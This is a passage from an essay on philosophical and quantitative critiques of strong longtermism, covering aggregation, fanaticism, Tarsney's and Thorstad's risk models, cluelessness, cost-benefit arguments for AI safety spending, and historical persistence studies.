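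A war that killed all eight billion people alive today would kill 80 million more than a war that killed 99% of them. If only the deaths of existing people count as losses, the larger war would be about 1% worse. If the 100 trillion people who might have lived also count as a loss, and the survivors of the smaller war would have recovered, the larger war would be more than 10,000 times worse.

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya argues that MacAskill's conclusions depend on contentious and counterintuitive claims about the value of creating happy people. Many people think morality requires them to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. Person-affecting views support this intuition by holding that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, extinction is terrible for those who die in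 it, but nobody is left afterwards to miss out on the next billion years.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that their argument doesn't depend on preventing extinction. In their AI scenarios, an enormous population exists either way, and the choice affects how well its members live. A person can be neutral about creating people and still think it bad for trillions of people to live under a permanent tyranny.

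Greaves and MacAskill's reply works against most person-affecting views but not the narrowest. A policy adopted now changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. Someone born under a dictatorship in 2400 might never have been born if people in 2026 had prevented it. On the narrowest view, that person has no complaint if their life is worth living. Greaves and MacAskill reject this view because it would undermine the duty to fight climate change, which will mostly harm people who are not yet born and whose identities depend on climate policy. That seems a good reason to reject it. Their reply also has a different weakness. The enormous populations in their AI scenarios might consist almost entirely of AI systems, so someone who doubts that AI systems can be conscious will count far fewer beings.

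If neutrality is correct, preventing extinction loses nearly all of its astronomical value, but preventing a lasting bad regime keeps much of its value. Strong longtermism would then depend entirely on its argument about AI, whose numerical estimates are the least well supported.

The minimum claim, that the future of intelligence deserves some researchers and some money, doesn't depend on step 1. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. If that catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now living, the spending saves 80,000 of them on average, at $12,500 each, which is about a third as cost-effective as bed nets. But they deliberately assume a low risk of 0.1%. At 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the cost falls to $250 a life, and AI safety is more cost-effective than bed nets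 even if only people alive today count. So even the marginal claim, about the next researcher or pound, could hold without step 1 if the risk is that high and money reduces it as they suppose.

### Debts to people now alive

Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, rejects the method of adding up wellbeing from no particular point of view. She argues that nobody can understand what is wrong with racist violence, or with the treatment of Indigenous peoples, without knowing how particular institutions produced it and who is still waiting for reparations. Because a total of wellbeing contains none of that history, she concludes that the method leaves injustice out. She also concludes that philosophers who ask in the abstract whether extra happy people improve the world have created their own puzzle. She directs these criticisms at both weak and strong longtermism.

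Crary's main example is climate change. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord rank it below AI and engineered diseases because it is less likely to cause extinction. Crary objects that climate change is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and that racialised and Indigenous groups suffer most because past injustice left them exposed. She also denies that longtermists discovered concern for the future, since environmental and anti-racist movements have long fought for a livable future.

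Other philosophers appeal to special relationships. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and perhaps people owe more to their contemporaries than to distant generations. Giving contemporaries more weight does little to weaken the argument. If people now alive count a hundred times as much as people in the far future, 100 trillion future people still count as much as a trillion present people, or 125 times the present population. Greaves and MacAskill likewise doubt that plausible forms of partiality discount the future enough to matter.

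Justice is harder to handle this way, because a debt can't be settled by doing more good elsewhere. Someone who owes a neighbour £1,000 still owes it after giving £2,000 to an excellent charity. Greaves and MacAskill answer that duties become more sensitive to consequences as the stakes rise. A person may refuse to wade into a pond to fetch a child's football, but not to save a drowning child. They argue that people ought to choose something close to the best option when a great deal is at stake, the personal cost is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition applies. They think all three conditions hold when someone decides where to give money already set aside for doing good.

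That last condition limits what they have shown. If Crary is right that rich countries owe reparations, that money was never theirs to give away, and the argument covers only what those countries have left after paying. A state could accept this and still have a large discretionary budget. But strong longtermism would then apply only to how the state spends that budget, whereas its defenders wanted it to settle what matters most in a society's biggest decisions.

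Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, defends present-day priorities while still comparing how much good each option would do. Crary quotes his suggestion that if this is a turning point in history, helping people out of poverty and into education is as likely to help as almost anything else, and if it isn't, the help will have done good anyway. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best thing for this century were also the best thing for the next million years. They seem right that the two probably differ, but Singer's policy would still do good if every estimate about the far future turned out to be worthless.

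If wellbeing can't be compared across distant groups, as Crary objects, then it can't be used to rank present people first either, and a funder with one grant still has to choose. She also criticises longtermist organisations for depending on billionaires and escaping democratic control, but those criticisms are about who should decide how to spend the money and don't show that people born in 2500 matter less.

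Crary's account of injustice does not exclude future victims. A permanent dictatorship would be an injustice with a history, and she wants a "just and livable future". Her argument seriously weakens strong longtermism as a guide to all of morality, but it is compatible with the minimum claim. The research she would find useful would probably include much more history and politics, and far fewer estimates of extinction risk.

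### Adding up very small benefits

Setiya describes a choice between saving a million lives today and lowering the risk of human extinction by one in a million. If at least eight trillion people are still to come, lowering the risk saves at least eight million lives in expectation, so by this arithmetic it is better to let the million die. He adds that a strict utilitarian would even kill a million people for the same gain, if there were no other adverse effects. Greaves and MacAskill reject the killing because they think prohibitions on atrocities are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always a less brutal way to achieve the same good. But a prohibition on killing doesn't protect people who die because money was spent on something other than saving them.

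The philosopher Emma Curran rejects adding up benefits in this way. In her first case, a bystander can stop a train to save a man lying on the track, but doing so will make the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the train hit him, however many passengers there are. No passenger's delay is nearly as bad as his death, and nobody experiences all the delays together.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist who can fund either treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or AI security research. The research would lower a country's risk of an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. In a country of 100 million people, that would save 50 lives on average, so research is the better choice if expected lives saved are added up. But each inhabitant gains only a one-in-two-million chance of avoiding death, while each patient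 is almost certain to be saved, so anyone who compares people's gains one at a time will choose the patients.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran points out that a catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one. The research therefore has a tiny chance of saving everyone, and each person's claim to it shrinks by the same tiny factor. This answers the argument that the research saves 50 people, whoever they turn out to be, because it cannot save exactly 50. The chapter appears in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which includes both supporters and critics.

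Some philosophers allow a limited form of addition, in which large harms to several people can together outweigh a slightly larger harm to one. They think it is right to save ten people from quadriplegia before saving one person from death. Curran argues that this doesn't justify long-term projects, because a tiny chance of benefit is too weak a claim to count against saving a life.

Curran's view has an awkward consequence, which she discusses at length. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million, and a government can either remove the danger or treat one dying patient. Removing the danger saves 5,000 lives on average, and most people would think the government ought to do it. But each resident's claim is tiny, so by Curran's comparison the government should treat the patient.

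Curran replies, first, that a government preparing for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions will almost certainly save somebody eventually, so it can justify the whole programme even if it cannot justify each project. Second, engineers know that evacuation plans work, so the only doubt is whether the volcano will erupt, and over a long enough period it probably will. By contrast, looking further ahead doesn't make anyone more confident that a given AI project will steer the far future. Curran admits that these replies have limits, since a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives would still rank below one certain rescue unless different people's claims can to some extent be added together.

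Greaves and MacAskill think objections of this kind would wrongly rule out some duties. Voting can be a duty, as could fighting for Britain in the Second World War, even though each act gives any other person only a minute expected benefit. They concede that these examples differ from giving up the chance to save many identified people.

Curran's argument defeats the claim that people have a duty to put the far future first, if one accepts her restrictions on adding up benefits to different people. It leaves open whether doing so would produce the most good. Her argument also depends on the facts, since a reliable method of controlling AI systems would be more like an evacuation plan than a gamble on the year 3000. The strictest version of her view also challenges the minimum claim, because it would count against a research centre whenever the same money could rescue someone. But it would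 count equally against medieval history and most of astronomy, so few people can use it against the study of intelligence alone. People who allow programmes like volcano monitoring don't have this objection to the minimum claim.

### Small chances of enormous value

Even people who are happy to add up benefits may refuse to let tiny probabilities dominate their choices. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times more, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always favours such gambles when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

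Their main reply comes from a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. In its example, someone who can save a thousand people for certain is offered a gamble that is 99% as likely to succeed but would save a thousand times as many. Refusing seems timid. But if the same trade is repeated about 2,750 times, the chance of success falls below one in a trillion. Anyone who accepts every trade must prefer the last gamble to the certain rescue, if preferring B to A and C to B means preferring C to A.

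To avoid that result, a theory has to refuse a trade at some point, where a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Beckstead and Thomas show that such timidity leads to extreme caution in some cases and makes choices depend on distant events that those choices cannot affect. These are real drawbacks, but it is much less obvious that they are worse than letting a thousand people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance. Greaves and MacAskill say that research on the alternatives is at an early stage.

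They add that the case for longtermism may not depend on such small chances. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets to reduce risks of around one in a million, and nobody calls them fanatics. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI spending would lower existential risk by one in 100,000, ten times that figure. But someone who gives $10,000 towards that billion lowers the risk by only one in ten billion.

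Unlike the case for seat belts, the longtermist case requires both that the spending avert a catastrophe and that the future be enormous. Greaves and MacAskill, for instance, reach 10^18 future people by allowing a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the Solar System. The chance that the $1 billion both prevents a catastrophe and secures that future is one in 100,000 multiplied by one in a billion, or one in 100 trillion. Ordinary precautions don't depend on odds that small. If humanity instead lasts a million years on Earth, the future is large without a second unlikely assumption, but then spending on asteroids and pandemics does less good per dollar than spending on bed nets, and the case again depends on the AI estimate.

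A person who ignores extremely small probabilities should reject the two larger population figures, and with them most of the evidence for strong longtermism outside AI. The minimum claim doesn't depend on those figures. A 5% risk to everyone alive isn't extremely small, and a society can reasonably pay people to study it even if no single donor is likely to make the difference.

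## Calculations of what work on the long-run future is worth

Step 3 of the argument is that study done now can make a lasting change to the course of intelligence. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates multiply a small change in the odds of catastrophe by the expected number of future people, so they depend heavily on what might happen after the catastrophe is averted. The philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney have both built models to estimate how much difference those later events make.

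### How soon later events cancel an effect

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. Tarsney counts only the benefits that the research would bring after that date.

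The benefits last only until some later event cancels them. A second catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if the first civilisation had died out, another might have evolved on Earth or arrived from another star, and from then on the extinction would have made no difference. Tarsney uses r for the expected number of such events per year. The chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), which reduces the expected value of later benefits just as a discount rate would, although the model gives later people's welfare the same weight as anyone else's.

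He chooses numbers that are unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that all of humanity works on nothing but survival for a thousand years, and that this raises its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^−14.

In the steady version of the model, people never leave the Solar System, and civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually. The first cancelling event comes after 1/r years on average, so the expected benefit of the research is about

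2 × 10^−14 × 6 × 10^9 ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r healthy years.

For work on the long-run future to do more good than the 10,000 healthy years from public health, r, the yearly rate of cancelling events, must be below 0.000000012, or less than one event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding.

In the expanding version, people begin to settle other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people at each star. The space they occupy grows with the cube of time. If r falls to a tenth, the benefit lasts ten times as long and reaches about a thousand times as many stars, so the total benefit grows 10,000-fold over much of the range. The threshold for r in this version is 0.000135 a year, which Tarsney thinks humanity could plausibly meet.

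Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that settlers would stop to fill each new planet before moving to the next. If they spend a thousand years on each planet and then move five light years, they advance at 0.5% of the speed of light, and the threshold becomes about nine times as strict.

| Assumptions | Research wins if cancelling events are rarer than one every |
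|---|---|
| Steady, Tarsney's cautious numbers | 83 million years |
| Steady, but $1 million changes the odds by one in ten billion and the future is 100 times as valuable | 170 years |
| Expanding at a tenth of the speed of light | 7,400 years |
| Expanding at Thorstad's speed | 69,000 years |

The two steady cases differ by a factor of 500,000, although both rest on assumptions that Tarsney takes seriously. In the model, the guess about what $1 million achieves matters as much as the guess about how long the achievement lasts, but a funder can't use the model to decide which case to believe.

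Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to settle on one value of r. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events happen no more than once in a million years. If both happen, the research would be 47 million times as good as public health. The chance of both is one in a million, which is enough to make the research 47 times as good on average.

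This argument is strong for anyone who accepts such sums, but Tarsney concedes that the advantage may depend on several assumptions with a combined probability of 10^−18 or less. An anonymous reviewer of his paper suggested that some of the more extravagant assumptions, such as stars surrounded by computers running simulated minds, might deserve a probability as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits the evidence doesn't settle it. People who refuse to let tiny probabilities dominate their choices, for the reasons in the previous section, can't rely on this part of his case.

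The rate r also depends on what a project tries to change. Tarsney expects it to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or carry it out themselves if nobody does so now. A higher r lowers the estimated value of much research on the long-run future of intelligence, which is about how people and machines will be governed. The exception is the kind of lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, in which AI systems preserve an institution for millions of years. If they are right that this is feasible, a political change could last as long as Tarsney's model requires. Step 3 would then depend on a claim about what AI can do, which is more specific than the claim that intelligence matters.

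### Why high risk can make survival worth less

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think existential risk is high should, in most models, value reducing it less. Let r now be the chance of extinction in each century, and v the value of a century that humanity survives. The expected value of the whole future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only 4v. Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. So the gain is

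f × r × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out of the gain. If r is 0.2, cutting this century's risk by 10% (f = 0.1) raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 0.02, the same 10% cut raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth no more than v.

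If ten billion people live in each century, a tenth of v is equivalent to a billion lives, which is still a great deal. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, and refuting that claim does not show that the work is a poor use of money.

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, which comes to about $1 per life if 10^14 people are still to come. With a constant 20% risk in every century, survival is worth 5v, or 50 billion lives, so the same $1 billion saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. That is 2,000 times the first figure but still half the price of saving a life with bed nets. A fairly small error in the one-in-100,000 figure would reverse the ranking.

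If risk instead falls from 0.2 to 0.001 after this century and stays there, surviving this century is worth v + 999v = 1,000v. A two-point rise in the chance of surviving is then worth 20v, 200 times the earlier gain. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils" hypothesis for the idea that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period before a long safe one. The figures below give the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%. The column for one dangerous century applies his formula, and the rest come from *High risk, low reward*.

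| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the first day, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

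Other changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk by less. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth 4.5v. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which few people know how to do, is worth about 0.56v. So anyone who thinks that the risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value needs a reason to expect the risk to fall steeply soon.

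Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall weak. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more and more on safety as they grow richer. But the danger in his model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry Ord most come from new technology. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend as much on safety as they should. Space settlement would protect people from asteroids, but these are a tiny part of the total risk Ord estimates, and a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

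In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside one further reason to expect the dangerous period to end, which is that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. This is the most important reason for the long-run future of intelligence, so his paper weakens the case for asteroid detection much more than the case for studying AI. But this reply requires AI to be dangerous now and to make the world extremely safe soon afterwards, and the single body that brings safety could also be the permanent dictatorship that people who use the reply fear.

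The fall in risk can matter even if it is unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that risk drops to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20%, the expected gain from the 10% cut is about 2.1v, or 21 times the gain under constant risk. Tarsney treats r the same way. This approach seems reasonable at 1%, and the objection to tiny probabilities becomes serious only when the chance of a safe future is far smaller.

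### Other charges of faulty arithmetic

Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He multiplied 10^−8 by the 10^16 people who could live if humanity lasts a billion years. Thorstad replies that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as if people could reduce it today. To have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need an average risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists expect this century. Even this small reduction may therefore require almost every later generation to be extraordinarily careful.

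Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's claim is, strictly speaking, true. The claim is much less misleading if nearly all the danger lies in this century, because a small cut in this century's risk is then a small cut in the total risk. The charge that it is misleading therefore depends partly on the dispute about the time of perils.

Thorstad also objects that people who estimate the value of reducing one risk often ignore all the others. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. Using one of their three estimates of that risk, they calculated that each extra year of human life would cost $18 to $50. When Thorstad includes a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000, because something else will probably kill the people the programme saves. If the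 programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. He estimates that the best global health work costs about $100 per year of life.

Those figures depend heavily on the assumptions he adds. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimates of biological risk and a total risk of 1% per century, saving a year of life costs $50 or less, even if the programme works for only one century. Under these assumptions, biosecurity is more cost-effective than global health.

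The third charge is that these calculations assume too many future people. Estimates such as 10^16 describe how many people the Earth could support, whereas demographers try to predict how many children people will have. In most rich countries, women have averaged fewer than two children for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility worldwide settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If 30 billion is right, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion for AI safety would save about 300,000 future lives at roughly $3,300 each, which is close to the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

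It would be rash to assume either that fertility will stay at one level for thousands of years or that people will fill every place they can. Thorstad points out that digital minds might behave differently, since someone could program them to want to multiply. Much of the remaining case for an enormous future therefore depends on whether such minds are possible and whether their lives would have value, both questions about the future of intelligence.

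Thorstad still does not reject all spending on the far future. In *The scope of longtermism*, he grants that a philanthropist with no prior commitment to a cause "could do far worse" than fund a longtermist one.

### Whether anyone can tell good effects from bad

All these models assume that people know whether a project will make the future better or worse. Tarsney quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that no rational person would base a choice on forecasts that extend beyond a few centuries. Philosophers now call the problem of not knowing an action's long-run effects "cluelessness".

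James Lenman gave the cluelessness objection its modern form in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, and a hundred generations later Adolf Hitler is among her descendants. Because most acts affect who is eventually born, the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Hilary Greaves answered in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these cases pose no problem for deciding what to do. Helping a stranger across the road is as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth as to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel. The hard cases are those where there are definite reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Saving children from malaria, for instance, may change how fast a population grows, which could help or harm later generations in ways that don't obviously balance.

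Andreas Mogensen takes this further in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). Someone in a hard case may have no single probability to use. If a project will either help the far future or harm it by the same amount, and every probability of help from 40% to 60% is equally reasonable, its expected effect is negative at 40% and positive at 60%. Mogensen considers a rule that one option beats another only if its expected effect is better at every probability in the range. He argues that people who follow this rule and care about the far future can't even say that a highly effective malaria charity beats one that grants wishes to sick children.

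Cluelessness about long-run effects is therefore a problem for bed nets as well, unless their supporters ignore the far future. Some longtermists hoped that preventing extinction would avoid this problem, since a future worth having requires someone to be alive in it. Thorstad doubts this, arguing that experts overlooked three considerations that each change the answer by orders of magnitude, and so have probably overlooked others.

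Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can be justified in believing that anything people do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead. In one of his arguments, he considers the possibility that the universe lasts for ever and that every act eventually has infinitely many good and bad effects. The expected value of any act would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. But this is equally true of giving a million dollars to charity and of spending it on burning down a neighbour's house, as he points out, so the argument can't favour present-day causes unless people agree to stop counting effects after some date. Schwitzgebel thinks longtermists who do this have given up the principle that all times count equally.

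Schwitzgebel's argument from ignorance is more troublesome. He tells a story in which nuclear war is good for the long run. Suppose humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction per century, and a nuclear war now would have a 5% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise frighten the survivors into cutting the risk to 1.9%. The war would raise humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel doesn't want a war, but he thinks this story is no less plausible than the one in which research on existential risk helps, and that people prefer the second because they find it more agreeable.

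One weakness in the comparison is that it sets the war against doing nothing. If a fright lasting 10,000 years is so valuable, it would be better to look for a way of making people cautious that doesn't kill anyone. Tarsney also replies more generally that good and bad effects would have to balance almost exactly to cancel out. If the odds were 50.1% to 49.9%, the size of the future would still make the difference important. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and says that people this ignorant of the effects should either treat the two sides as exactly equal or give up the calculation. More modelling won't resolve the dispute, because it is about whether someone who has no idea of the odds should assign a probability at all.

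Schwitzgebel argued in an earlier essay that humanity can't last a million years if it faces a 1% risk of extinction every century. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and rejects this argument. At exactly 1%, the chance of surviving that long is about 2 in 10^44. But nobody knows that the risk will stay at 1%. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the risk falls to one in a million per year, humanity has at least a 0.04% chance of lasting a million years, which is small but not negligible.

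In *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future*, published in The Latecomer, Schwitzgebel allows guesses about the consequences of an action over the next hundred years, and maybe the next thousand. His argument therefore doesn't apply to much of the AI work it is supposed to discredit, which is about the next fifty years.

### When it pays to study something not worth doing

Tarsney writes that people might fail to improve the far future either because nothing they could do would make a lasting difference, or because nobody can identify the actions that would. He finds the second reason much more plausible, because someone who knew the true odds of every possible action's outcomes could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it.

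Research on the long-run future is useless if no action would work, but if the obstacle is ignorance, research might remove it. A funder could then have good reason to pay for research while refusing to pay for action. The benefit of such research can be measured by its value of information, which is the average improvement in a decision that comes from studying the question first.

Suppose a funder has £100 million. A reliable cause produces one unit of good per pound. A long-run project has a 5% chance of producing ten units per pound and otherwise produces nothing, so it yields an average of 0.5 units per pound. Without further information, the funder should choose the reliable cause, which would produce 100 million units.

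Now a research team offers a £5 million study of whether the long-run project works, which leaves £95 million to spend. If the study finds the answer, there are two possibilities:

- With a 5% chance the project works, and the funder gets 950 million units from it.
- With a 95% chance it doesn't, and the funder gets 95 million units from the reliable cause.

The average is 47.5 million plus 90.25 million, or 137.75 million units. If the study finds nothing, the funder supports the reliable cause instead and gets 95 million. A successful study is therefore worth 42.75 million units more than a failed one. The money spent on the study would otherwise have bought 5 million units, so the study is worth funding if its chance of success is at least 5 ÷ 42.75, or about 12%.

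This is probably the best argument for a research centre on the long-run future, because it holds even when the project under study is a bad bet. But it fails if no finding would change the decision. If the long-run project could never produce more than 0.9 units per pound, even a perfect study would be a waste of money. A study would also be a waste if its results arrived after the funder had to choose, or if the funder ignored them.

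Misleading results are a bigger worry here, because nobody can wait a thousand years to check them. Suppose the study always gives an answer, but is right only 70% of the time, both when the project works and when it doesn't. When it reports success, the chance that the project works is only about 11%, since most projects of this kind fail and some of the failures look like successes. Acting on the study then yields about 98 million units on average, less than the funder would have had without it, so research on the far future can have negative value if people trust it too much. At 80% accuracy, the average is 111 million.

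The example also uses a 5% chance of a tenfold return, whereas longtermist estimates often involve much smaller chances of much larger returns. Suppose the project has a one-in-a-million chance of producing 500,000 units per pound. Its average yield is still 0.5 units per pound, and a perfect study looks slightly more valuable than before, but in 999,999 cases out of a million the funder loses £5 million. Any objection to gambling on tiny probabilities therefore applies to the study too.

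Value of information can also be used to argue for research on rival causes. A trial that compares two malaria programmes might have a good chance of changing where the money goes, and it produces results within a few years. Value of information supports putting research on the long-run future ahead of other research only if, for the same money, the long-run research is more likely to change an important decision.

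### Benefits to people now alive

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the far future out of their main calculation. In their *Essays on Longtermism* chapter, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to reduce catastrophic risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters.

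Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death by looking at what people will pay for them. If people typically pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 people together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The United States has about 330 million people. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk, $1 billion of AI safety work saves 3,300 of them on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth $33 billion, or 33 times the cost, counting only Americans alive today.

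Shulman and Thornley think this argument suits a democracy better than strong longtermism does. Strong longtermism would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would reasonably refuse. They argue that a government consistently following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one following strong longtermism.

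Thorstad does not object to work of this kind. *High risk, low reward* accepts that some efforts may be cost-effective for people alive today, and says that its models do little to challenge them. Most of Schwitzgebel's objections don't defeat the argument either, because it concerns only the coming decades. But it still depends on knowing that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. If the true figure is a hundred times smaller, the American programme costs three times what it is worth.

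Passing this test is also much easier than beating the best alternative. The American programme costs about $300,000 for each American life saved, far less than the $10 million at which the government values a life. But for a philanthropist who counts only people now alive, bed nets are still a better use of money unless the risk is higher than Greaves and MacAskill assume. So Shulman and Thornley's argument gives governments a strong reason to accept the minimum claim and to spend considerably more than they do, but it doesn't establish the marginal claim for philanthropists.

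It also covers only part of the subject. Research on how values might drift over centuries, or on what a civilisation of digital minds would owe its members, does little for anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that citizens would pay a modest amount for some projects that mainly benefit future people, such as refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe, because they care what happens to humanity.

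## What the study of history contributes

Every calculation of the value of long-run work needs estimates of how often catastrophes happen, how long a change lasts and how much effort it takes to prevent harm. Nobody can observe the future, so these numbers have to come from past events or from theories tested on past events. Arguments about the future of intelligence also rely on history, although Hawking contrasted the two. Thorstad bases his doubts about an intelligence explosion on evidence from industries where ideas became harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the decades that factories took to adopt electricity, and the lock-in argument starts from the reasons institutions have drifted in the past. Trend lines drawn through last year's AI models also use data from the past.

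A person who studied the future without studying the past would have very little to work with. But history may not support every claim people base on it, and some of the best-known historical evidence has turned out to be weaker than it looked.

### Effects that last for centuries

Step 3 of the argument, that study done now can make a lasting change, is easier to believe if things people did centuries ago still shape how their descendants live. Economists have looked for such effects in persistence studies.

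Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) estimates how many people slave traders took from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900. Shipping records show which ports the ships left from, but many captives came from further inland, so Nunn also used court papers, plantation inventories and other documents that recorded captives' ethnic origins. For example, if 100,000 people left from a coastal country, and the documents named four of its people for every one from the country behind it, he assigned 80,000 to the coastal country and 20,000 to the inland one.

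The countries that lost the most people for their size are the poorest today. If the relationship is causal, a country with average income in 2000 ($1,249 a head) would have had about $1,864, or 50% more, had its losses been one standard deviation smaller.

Nunn found that the areas with the densest populations in 1400, a rough sign of prosperity, tended to lose more people to the slave trades. This is evidence against the explanation that poor societies were more likely to sell captives and stayed poor for other reasons. Portuguese traders needed partners with markets and a working government, such as the Kongo kingdom, while violent resistance in Gabon kept the trade there small. Nunn also used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, assuming that this distance affects modern income only through the slave trades, and the results again suggested lasting damage. The likely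 causes include raids that turned neighbouring villages against each other, and courts that began to punish people with enslavement instead of fines or exile.

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. She thought that farming with a plough gave men an advantage because it takes upper-body strength, whereas women could farm with hoes as well as men could. On her account, societies that used ploughs came to believe that women belong at home, and kept that belief after most people stopped farming. Across 177 countries, women's labour force participation averaged 51%. After allowing for differences such as climate and early political development, it was about 15 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had.

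Beliefs, laws or industries could explain why fewer women work outside the home in societies that traditionally used the plough. Alesina and colleagues therefore looked at the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who grew up under the same laws but had different ancestors. Women whose ancestors came from plough-using societies were still less likely to work outside the home.

Both findings now look less certain. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 50 countries don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence. If income and slave exports each vary smoothly across a map for unrelated reasons, they will often correlate by chance. Morgan Kelly, in *Understanding Persistence*, checked 25 well-known studies for such geographical trends and found that accounting for them typically shrank the effects by more than half.

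Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how easily unrelated things can appear to be related. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each town two values that were unrelated, except that both varied smoothly from place to place. A standard test ought to find a "significant" relationship in about 5% of such trials, but it found one in 38%.

A re-analysis of 30 persistence studies retested one leading result from each, using methods that allow for the resemblance between neighbours. Most of the original papers had reported that chance alone would produce a relationship so strong at most about once in a thousand times. After the correction, only two of the 30 results passed the usual 5% test, one of them from a study of the Spanish Inquisition. In the study of the slave trades, chance alone would produce a result this strong 24% of the time,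 or 9% with a less demanding correction. The corresponding figures for the study of the plough were 18% and 28%.

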